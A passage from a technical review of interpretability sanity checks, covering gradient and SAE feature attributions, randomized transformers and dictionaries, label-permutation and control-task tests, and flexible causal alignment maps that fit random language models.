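Suppose the clean prompt is "The teacher", the corrupted prompt is "The teachers", and the metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature for plural nouns has activation 0 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the metric along the feature's direction is 0.3. The feature's score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so patching it alone should move the metric by about 1.2 towards "are".

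The error term's score is likewise the change in the error vector times the gradient at x. If the program computes the error as x minus the SAE's reconstruction and backpropagates through that subtraction, every feature's gradient is exactly zero, because raising a feature lowers the error by the same amount. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant in the backward pass.

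They found that the plain gradient score was accurate for most features but too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They used integrated gradients in their experiments because that method was much more accurate there.

Adding up the plain scores gives a useful identity:

$$\sum_i \text{score}_i+(\epsilon^{corr}-\epsilon^{clean})\cdot\nabla_x m=(x^{corr}-x^{clean})\cdot\nabla_x m$$

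The right-hand side doesn't involve the SAE, so the language model determines the total and the SAE only divides it between its features and the error. If the total is −3.0, a good SAE might assign −2.5 to its features and −0.5 to the error, while an SAE with random weights might assign −0.4 and −2.6. Both pairs sum to −3.0, so a correct total is no evidence that the SAE is good.

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms from their circuits, the model's performance collapsed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the interpretable part of such a circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder. Any randomization test on features should therefore also report the error terms' score.

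### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Every weight is a Gaussian draw with the mean and variance of the trained matrix it replaces |
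| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the trained input embeddings and unembedding stay |
| Step 0 | The weights are the ones the model had before training |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs |

They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero. Here k was 32, and the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Each SAE covered one layer and trained on 100 million tokens. Repeating some runs with a billion tokens gave similar results.

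To test whether the features were interpretable, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 from each SAE and scored them by "fuzzing". For each feature, a large language model (Llama 3.1 70B) was given examples of text that activate it and wrote a short description. The same model was then given texts with some tokens marked and, using only the description, judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a text whose marked tokens activate the feature is rated higher than one whose marked tokens don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

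On Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the three randomized ones overlap, while the noise control is close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of the trained model. Random models scored lower than trained ones at small sizes, such as Pythia-70M, and the gap narrowed in larger models. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with several random seeds only on Pythia-70M, so it is hard to say whether a small difference in a larger model is real.

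The randomization method also mattered. Both re-randomized versions were closer to the trained model than the step-0 version, probably because they keep the typical size of the trained weights. Someone who used only the step-0 version could mistake a difference in weight size for an effect of learning.

Another result suggests that fuzzing is an insensitive measure. Heap and colleagues also trained a very small SAE on Pythia-1B, with a dictionary only twice as wide as the residual stream and four active features per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAEs did, but its fuzzing scores were similar. Fuzzing could therefore easily miss a difference between trained and random language models.

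### Token entropy did separate them

Many features from random models respond to a single token. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, for instance, one feature's top examples all contain "papers" and another's all contain "trainers". By contrast, one feature from the trained model responds to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

The written descriptions can hide this difference. In a fully re-randomized model, one feature activates on "Stark" in all of its strongest examples, as in Starkville or Tony Stark. Its description, nouns for people or entities with authority over something, makes it sound like an abstract concept, although the examples show only a word fragment.

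Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

with the logarithm in base 2, so that the unit is bits. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

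In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had the highest entropy because its features fired on many unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning.

Entropy and fuzzing are more informative together. In random models, features that responded to more tokens generally had worse descriptions. In the trained model, some features responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Averages over all features hid these, so Heap and colleagues attribute the problem to the aggregate scores and don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title makes a narrower claim, about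 the metrics, which the evidence supports better.

### Where the features of a random model come from

A random network can preserve sparse structure that was already in its input. Heap and colleagues show this for a single matrix. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and D packs them into a shorter vector. A random weight matrix W turns x into

$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

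which is the same sparse list z packed by a different matrix. An SAE that could recover z from x may therefore be able to recover it from Wx as well.

A token's identity is an extreme case of such a list, because exactly one of about 50,000 entries is active. Each token always enters the model as the same vector, which the residual stream carries up through the random layers. This would explain why the noise control did so badly, since it kept all the trained weights but destroyed the link between a token and its vector.

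Random layers may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, SAEs needed fewer active features to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs. The same happened with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure to preserve. They leave open whether preserving the input's sparsity or adding to it matters more in a full transformer.

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier comparisons that found a clear difference between trained and random models. In one of them, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that automated interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models.

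In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models that had learned to play chess, and recovered much more meaningful structure than from random models. Heap and colleagues point out that chess differs greatly from language. A word with a particular meaning appears rarely in text, so meaning and sparsity tend to go together, but a useful chess concept need not be rare. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Whether a knight is on a certain square depends on a series of moves, so a feature that responds to one token can't track it. If so, chess separates trained from random models for the same reason that token entropy does.

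A single-token feature can still have an attribution score that reflects what the model learned. An SAE trained on a random model could probably produce a feature for the token "Colosseum", but whether that feature pushes the output towards "Rome" depends on what the later layers learned to do with it. A feature for an abstract concept could also have an uninformative score, if the score is high only because the feature's activation changes a lot between the two prompts.

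### Random dictionaries on a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomized the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations from x, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE. The first has a frozen decoder, so its directions stay random. The second has a frozen encoder, so each feature responds to a random pattern, and training can adjust only the feature's threshold and direction. The third has a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

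The main experiments used the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The dictionary had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. The table gives the results for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
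| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can change one fact without changing related facts. For example, an edit might make the model answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

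Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe features and another use the descriptions to predict which texts activate each feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features could be predicted with more than 70% accuracy.

They conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is well supported. In a separate experiment on artificial data, where the true features were known, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

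The claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across three layers in two language models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a restricted SAE in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference.

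Many of the ties in causal editing also mean little, because in those cases even the best SAE barely beats an edit that does nothing. The score is the average of two parts, which measure whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52. On Llama-3-8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained 0% of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, so it had evidently learned nothing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

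At layer 12 the fully trained SAE did much better than that, and only the soft-frozen decoder kept up with it. But the soft-frozen decoder is less random than it seems. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start w can be written as

$$v=0.8\,w+0.6\,u$$

where u is any unit vector at right angles to w. Training is free to choose u. If u points along a true feature of the language model, then v has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and in so many dimensions the cosine similarity of two unrelated directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A value of 0.6 would be almost impossible by chance.

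Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the random starting points have practically no chance of lying within the 0.8 limit of a given feature. But a direction can be useful without matching a feature that closely, and it can get nearly all of its attribution score from the learned part. If u points along the gradient, the learned part contributes 0.6 times the gradient's length to the feature's gradient, and the random part typically contributes about 0.02 times that length.

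Their own results suggest that much of the SAE's performance comes from the learned part. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, u could contribute at most 0.31, but the SAE still explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.681 on causal editing. With directions drawn in the same way but fully frozen, those numbers fell to 43% and 0.562. Probing accuracy, however, was slightly higher with frozen directions (0.669) than with the 0.95 limit (0.637). Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of random features, one will probably correlate with any given concept by chance.

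These experiments all used a trained language model, so they can't show whether SAE features depend on what the model learned. A random feature that predicts someone's profession is still computed from the trained model's activations. Heap and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which they randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. Neither group computed gradient attributions.

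### Most features score zero whatever the weights

The simplest test for the gradient score keeps the SAE fixed and randomizes only the layers above it, so only the gradient changes. But nearly all the scores are zero before and after randomization, which can make the result look far worse than it is.

The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 features, with about 100 active at a typical token. Suppose that, at one token, 60 features are active on at least one of the two prompts. The other 16,324 don't change between the prompts, so they score exactly zero with any gradient. Even if the randomized layers put the 60 active features in a completely random order, the expected rank correlation between the old and new absolute scores is

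$$\rho=\frac{3mn}{3mn+k^2-1}$$

where n is the number of features, k the number with scores other than zero, and m = n − k. With n = 16,384 and k = 60 this is 0.999996. A tester who reported that number might conclude that the method ignores the later layers, although the order of the active features had changed completely.

The blank background of MNIST digits has the same effect on gradient times input, but the problem is much worse with an SAE, because over 99% of its features are inactive.

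Averaging over many prompts helps less than one might expect. If only 5,000 of the 16,384 features are ever active in the dataset, putting those 5,000 in random order still gives a correlation of about 0.96.

When scores are signed, positive scores rank above the block of zeros and negative scores below it, so the correlation is roughly the share of active features that keep their sign minus the share that change it. If the signs in the randomized model are independent coin flips, this difference averages zero. With 60 features its standard deviation is about 0.13, so a single random model could easily give 0.2 or −0.2. The correlation still barely reflects whether the largest scores stayed the largest, because the gap in rank between positive and negative features is much wider than the differences within each group.

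The tester should therefore drop every feature that is inactive on both prompts and compute both correlations on the rest. The overlap expected by chance between lists of top features should also be calculated from active features only. Two random lists of 50 features share 0.15 features on average if they are drawn from the whole dictionary, but about 42 if they are drawn from the same 60 active features.

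As with heads and neurons, the tester should also correct the absolute scores for activation size. For a feature, this only requires dividing the score by the size of the feature's activation change, because every feature direction has length 1.

The patch value also matters. Marks and colleagues found some features in Gemma-2-2B's SAEs that respond mainly to the marker at the start of every text. These features are hard to interpret but can have large effects on the output. When the patch value is zero, the score of such a feature includes its whole activation, so the feature could rank high even with a random gradient. When the patch value comes from a matched prompt, the score is zero, because nothing comes before the marker and the activation is therefore the same on both prompts.

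Inactive features can also weaken controls that leave the language model intact. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They used feature attributions to find features that contributed to its answers, and people judged 55 of them unrelated to profession. Setting these 55 to zero raised the classifier's accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced test set and lowered its accuracy at predicting gender from 87.4% to 54.0%. Setting the same number of random features to zero changed almost nothing.

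This shows that the selected features matter to the classifier. But only 12% to 44% of the features in Pythia-70M's attention and MLP dictionaries were active on a batch of 512 tokens. Most of the random features were probably inactive on a typical biography, so setting them to zero couldn't have had any effect. Drawing the random features from those that are active on the biographies would be a much harder control, and would show whether the attributions and the human judgement add any information beyond which features are active.

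### Retraining the SAE leaves nothing to match

Keeping the SAE fixed works only if the layers below it stay fixed too. If the tester randomizes the whole language model, the SAE receives activations unlike those it was trained on. It may reconstruct them badly, and much of the attribution could then move to the error term. The feature scores would change, but partly because the SAE no longer fits the model.

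The alternative is to train a new SAE on the random model, as Heap and colleagues did. The new SAE fits, but its features don't correspond to the old ones. SAE features are numbered as arbitrarily as heads, so feature 4,017 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 4,017 in another, and a rank correlation by feature number would be about zero for any scoring method.

Matching features by direction doesn't solve this. If the embeddings are random too, the two language models use unrelated directions for the same token. In a stream with 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a feature among 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

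Using the same random seed for both SAEs can create false matches. Korznikov and colleagues tracked one SAE through training and found that after 5% of the steps it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved. Suppose two SAEs start from the same directions and both end with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to them. Even if what they learned is unrelated, features with the same index will have a cosine similarity of 0.64 with each other.

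The lack of a match isn't evidence of learning either, because SAEs depend heavily on their initialization. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features." A tester who wants to match features across models should first train two SAEs with different seeds on the same trained model, to see how many features match when the language model hasn't changed.

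Researchers could match some features across the two dictionaries by the texts that activate them. Both dictionaries might contain a feature for "papers", for example. But a random model has mostly single-token features, so the comparison would leave out the abstract features that researchers most want to test.

The tester can compare the overall pattern of scores without any matching. This includes the error term's share of the attribution, the number of features that make up half of the total absolute score, and the token entropy of the top features. In a random model, most of the top features for the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts should respond to the landmark names, because only those tokens differ. If the trained model's top features also responded only to the landmark names, a researcher would learn little more from the list than from comparing the two prompts.

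## What happens when the labels or the task are randomized instead of the weights?

Many component scores are hard to interpret in a model with random weights because the model can't do the task. The data randomization test avoids this problem by comparing a model trained on the true labels with one trained on randomized labels. Both models learn their labels, so each produces a definite answer for the scores to explain.

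### Permuting the labels of a language model

Each token in a language model's training text is the label for the text before it, and then part of the input for the next prediction. Shuffling the text would therefore change the inputs as well as the labels, so the tester has to keep the input text intact and replace only the targets.

Even then, a large model couldn't memorize the shuffled text. Storing each token takes roughly 10 bits, because the surrounding text doesn't help predict it. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so memorizing them all would take 3 trillion bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the model with 2.8 billion parameters can hold 45 billion bits, or 1.5% of what it would need. It would learn little beyond how common each token is, and training it would take as much compute as the original run.

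Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier on shuffled labels is much more practical, since 10,000 yes-or-no labels contain only 10,000 bits. It also keeps the heads comparable, because two classifiers fine-tuned from the same model start with the same heads, unlike two models with different random starting weights. But those heads learned most of what they do from ordinary text, so their attribution scores may rightly stay similar when the labels are shuffled. The tester needs a third classifier, trained on the correctly labeled examples in a different order, to see how much the scores vary when the labels are the same.

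Training a small transformer from scratch removes the influence of earlier training, but it means working with a toy model. The remaining substitutes keep the language model's weights fixed and randomize the answers elsewhere.

### Swapping the answers in the metric

The cheapest substitute exchanges the right and wrong answers in the output metric. Suppose the metric m is the logit of answer A minus the logit of answer B. After the swap it is −m, so its gradient also changes sign. The activation change Δa stays the same, and so

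$$\text{score}_{\text{swapped}}=\Delta a\cdot\nabla_a(-m)=-\,\text{score}$$

Every score reverses its sign, and the ranking by absolute score stays the same. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses the same identity to check its calculations.

Other metrics that depend only on the difference between the two logits have the same problem. One example is the log probability of the right answer when the model has to choose between A and B. If that probability is 0.9, the metric's slope with respect to the logit difference is 0.1 before the swap and −0.9 after it. All scores on that prompt become nine times as large and change sign, but their ranking by absolute value stays the same.

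Suppose a head scores +2 on each of 100 prompts. If the tester swaps the answers on each prompt with probability 1/2, the head scores +2 or −2 at random. Its mean score then has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 2/√100, or 0.2, but its mean absolute score is still 2. Depending on which mean they use, testers could report that the head's score vanished under random labels or that it didn't change, although the model and its activations were identical throughout.

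The signed version tests whether a head pushes in the same direction on most prompts. A mean of 2 is ten standard deviations from zero, while a head that scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half has a mean of zero. But this is a weak standard, because a head in an untrained model could also pass by pushing slightly towards "Paris" every time if all 100 prompts are variations on the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum sentences.

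*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* also uses a permutation test to check its search for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often a symbol occurs in the prompt. Each of the 99 trials swaps the high-count and low-count prompts of each pair with probability 1/2, then repeats the whole selection of heads, because the best 12 of 384 heads will look somewhat useful even on noise. The test averages the signed scores before taking absolute values, so the swaps tend to cancel the scores of a head with a consistent effect. It requires at least eight different pairs because, with only one, a swap would reverse the signs and leave the absolute values unchanged.

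Replacing the answers with unrelated tokens is more informative than swapping them. The paper chose its heads using the words "various" and "successful" as the two answers. It then tested the same heads on the same prompts with 256 random pairs of tokens as the answers, in each of four symbol orders. The heads passed a test if removing them eliminated at least 85% of the effect and patching them recovered at least 70%. They passed only about 6% of the 1,024 tests. The heads' influence evidently depends on the answers, although heads that carried 60% of an effect would also have failed.

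Shuffling is also useful when the labels determine which texts are compared. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looks for SAE features whose average activation differs between two groups of texts. It shuffled the group labels 200 times and recorded the largest difference among all features each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 3.34, while the largest difference with the real labels was 31.55. Comparing maxima accounts for differences that are likely to arise by chance among so many features.

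Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation made the results look larger under random labels than under real ones, because the standard deviation was then mostly reconstruction noise. The test also used only activations, so it shows that the features distinguish the two groups but not that they affect the model's output.

### Shuffling the labels inside the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of words with their opposites. Shuffling the labels in these examples requires no training. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) scores attention heads this way, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same method with ten examples per prompt. For each head, the researchers average its output over prompts with correct labels, insert this average into a prompt with shuffled labels, and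 measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

The shuffled prompt is part of the score here, like the corrupted prompt in activation patching, so it isn't a null model. A null version would compute the average over shuffled prompts too. A head that still scored high would be supplying something other than the relation between inputs and labels, such as the fact that every answer is an adjective.

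Exchanging labels in the prompt also does more than reverse a sign, because the labels are part of the model's input. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) ran each prompt with natural labels and with exchanged labels, so that, for example, texts about animals carried the other topic's label. Let R be the part of the model's preference that follows the examples and P the part that follows the labels' ordinary meaning. The preference for the label shown in the examples is R + P with natural labels and R − P with exchanged ones, so half the sum of the two results is R and half their difference is P.

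In three language models, R was 2.7 to 2.9 nats and P was 2.2 to 2.7 nats. A preference of 1 nat makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as the other. R and P nearly cancelled when the labels were exchanged. In Llama and SmolLM3, the circuit the paper had found with arbitrary labels kept 86% and 81% of R, whereas random sets lost 2.4 and 2.8 nats, which is most of R. This is evidence that the circuit uses the labels in the prompt, which swapping the labels only in the metric couldn't have provided.

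### Control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe with 97% accuracy may be using grammatical information in the activations, or the probe itself may have learned which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels to distinguish these two explanations.

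Hewitt and Liang's control task for part-of-speech tagging randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real tags. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks.

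| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large MLP can memorize almost any labels. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

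*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity harder to interpret as a property of the probe alone.

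Later controls shuffle labels within groups to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state would lead to the right answer. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

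Control tasks retrain the probe and leave the language model unchanged, so they test how much the probe can learn by itself. Attribution patching has no trained parameters, so it can't memorize labels. But researchers could use a probe's output as the metric and compute attributions for a probe trained on the real labels and one trained on the control labels. If the same heads ranked highest for both, the scores would probably reflect which heads carry the word's identity rather than its grammar.

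### Models that have memorized wrong labels

A model that has memorized permuted labels still relies on some of its components, and removing them should change its answers. A sound attribution method should therefore give different scores for the true-label and permuted-label models, but the permuted-label model's scores shouldn't be near zero. The tester has to use training examples, since the permuted-label model can only guess on new ones.

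Some scores may stay similar for good reasons when the labels are randomized. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training image classifiers on entirely random labels sometimes helped them learn a real task afterwards, so they had evidently learned something about the images. If the early layers of a language model trained on permuted labels also learn ordinary properties of text, then similar scores in those layers are not evidence that the attribution method is faulty.

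Non-exhaustive searches found no study that compares attributions to heads, neurons or SAE features between a model trained on true labels and one trained on fully permuted labels. In the closest experiment, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch with 5% wrong labels in *Reason to Rote*. One model learned to add four-digit numbers, and another to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Both memorized the wrong answers and still did nearly perfectly on new examples.

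Du and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find one circuit for memorized wrong answers and another for correct answers to new questions. In the question-answering model, the circuits overlapped heavily, and the circuit for correct answers appeared to be a subset of the other. In the addition model, disabling two heads that read the first digit of each number damaged correct answers much more than memorized ones. Disabling two heads that read the second digits had only a mild effect on correct answers but clearly damaged memorized ones.

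The model often used the same neurons for memorization and correct addition, with slightly different activations. For example, it had memorized 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the right answer is 7564. The neuron that most influenced this answer had an activation of 2.07 on the problem at an early checkpoint, when the model still added correctly, and 0.18 at the end of training. Restoring the early activations sharply reduced memorization and left correct addition almost intact.

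These results fit the prediction that scores should change without vanishing, but they may not carry over to a full permutation. When 5% of the labels are wrong, the rule for addition still works for the other 95%, so the model can memorize the exceptions by adjusting a calculation it already uses for the rest. If all the labels were permuted, it would have no rule to adjust. Also, both circuits come from the same trained model, while the data randomization test compares two trained models.

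It's harder to predict whether permuted labels will make attributions more concentrated or more spread out, so a tester shouldn't assume either. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with 10% wrong labels, then removed the most important neurons for one example at a time until the prediction changed. Memorized examples took about a third as many removals as correctly labelled ones, and the neurons lay in similar layers. Memorization therefore depended on fewer neurons in these networks, but it seemed to involve a larger circuit in the transformers of Du and colleagues.

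### Changing the task instead of the labels

Two papers from 2026 compare circuits for different tasks, which is easier than retraining a model on random labels. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples of two tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. One pair was addition and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges. The table shows the circuits' faithfulness.

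| Examples used to find the circuit | On addition | On entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so EAP-IG's scores clearly depend on the task. But the mixed circuit works on both, and its faithfulness doesn't reveal that it combines two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It contains only 43% of the edges of an addition circuit of the same size, yet it is just as faithful on addition. Many of the addition circuit's edges therefore seem unnecessary, unless edges from the other task replace them.

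Rai and colleagues also grouped examples by their attribution scores, with random groups as a control. In mixtures of two tasks, each score-based group contained only one task, while circuits from random groups worked for both tasks. The method was less successful with variants of a single task. In seven pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked well on the other variant. Circuits from score-based groups separated the two variants clearly in four of these pairs and weakly in a fifth, compared with two pairs for random groups. In the other 129 pairs, score-based groups weren't consistently better than random ones.

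*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much less dependence on the task when it scored whole heads and MLP blocks. It tested six tasks and five models, and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. It set each circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. The specificity gap is the loss from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit.

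With EAP-IG, this gap was 0.7 percentage points for heads and MLP blocks but 29.4 points for neurons. But the neuron circuits also varied much more between examples. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks in a single example's circuit, but only 3.9% of the neurons. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results to neurons.

Component circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two random sets, each containing 10% of the components, would have an overlap of about 0.05. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared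 by all six circuits were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components.

EAP-IG may still have scored the MLP blocks correctly, because removing the shared components damaged performance on most tasks. But a list made up mostly of MLP blocks would probably look similar for a model with permuted labels, so a tester should compare heads with heads and MLP blocks with MLP blocks. For neurons and SAE features, the lists vary so much between examples that the tester should first measure the overlap between two halves of the same dataset.

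Both papers use trained models on real tasks, and neither randomizes labels. They show whether attributions distinguish one learned behavior from another, whereas the data randomization test checks whether attributions depend on the relation between inputs and labels in the training data. Different tasks also come with different prompts, which change the activations even in an untrained model, so some of the difference between an addition circuit and an entity-binding circuit could come from the text alone. Training two classifiers on the same texts, one with true labels and one with permuted labels, would hold the text constant.

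## Do circuit-finding, causal and probing methods return explanations for random language models?

Researchers have tested several other methods for internal components on random networks, and some give excellent results even though the networks have learned nothing. The ones that do usually fit parameters or choose among many candidates, so it matters what each experiment randomized and how flexible its search was.

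### Aligning a random language model with an algorithm

Causal alignment methods start from a proposed algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. For the IOI task, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, the order of the names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver is named first, so the algorithm outputs the second name, "Mary". If Mary gives the drink, it outputs "John".

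To check whether part of an activation vector holds this variable, researchers copy that part from a run on a source prompt into a run on a base prompt. Suppose the base prompt is the one above, and in the source prompt the person named second does the giving. If the copied part holds only the order of the names, the model should now answer "John". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer. Guessing between the two names gives an IIA of 50%.

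The variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) passes the activation vector through an invertible map, swaps some coordinates of the result and then undoes the map. Gradient descent adjusts the map so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced DAS, used rotations as the map. Sutter and colleagues also tried reversible neural networks, which are much more flexible.

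They ran both kinds of search on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates at the middle layer. With the flexible map, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task even when fully trained, and the search aligned them better before training than after. On Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, although the model only starts to learn the task around step 3,000.

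Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained Pythia-410M, and during training their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the map's flexibility causes the false positives, because the models, prompts and score were the same in both cases.

Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in a small MLP. It takes two pairs of short vectors and has to output "true" when both pairs match or neither does. In a random version of this network, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% for an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately. In the trained network, IIA with rotations dropped sharply in the third layer, but the flexible map hid this difference, with nearly perfect IIA in all three layers.

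The IOI result depends on the names in the prompts. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with none of the training names, even the flexible map found no alignment that worked in the random Pythia-410M. In the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the rotation still did reasonably well. Testing on new names would have exposed this false positive without a random model.

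### What a flexible map can do

The difference between the two maps is easiest to see in the vector that each puts back into the model. Let $h_b$ be the activation vector on the base prompt and $h_s$ the one on the source prompt. After a rotation, a swap and the reverse rotation, the result is

$$h' = h_b + P\,(h_s-h_b)$$

where P is the projection onto the swapped directions. Training can choose only which directions to swap. The new vector can never be further from $h_b$ than $h_s$ is, and everything it contains comes directly from one of the two prompts. If the random layers above don't separate "John" from "Mary" along any of these directions, no rotation will help.

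With a flexible map φ, the result is

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_s)]_1,\;[\phi(h_b)]_2\big)$$

where the subscript 1 marks the swapped coordinates and 2 the rest. The new vector can lie far from both of the originals. Training can therefore use φ as a lookup table. For each combination of source and base, it finds an activation vector from which the random layers happen to produce the right name, and sends the combination there. A name that never appeared in training has no entry in the table, which would explain why the random model failed on new names.

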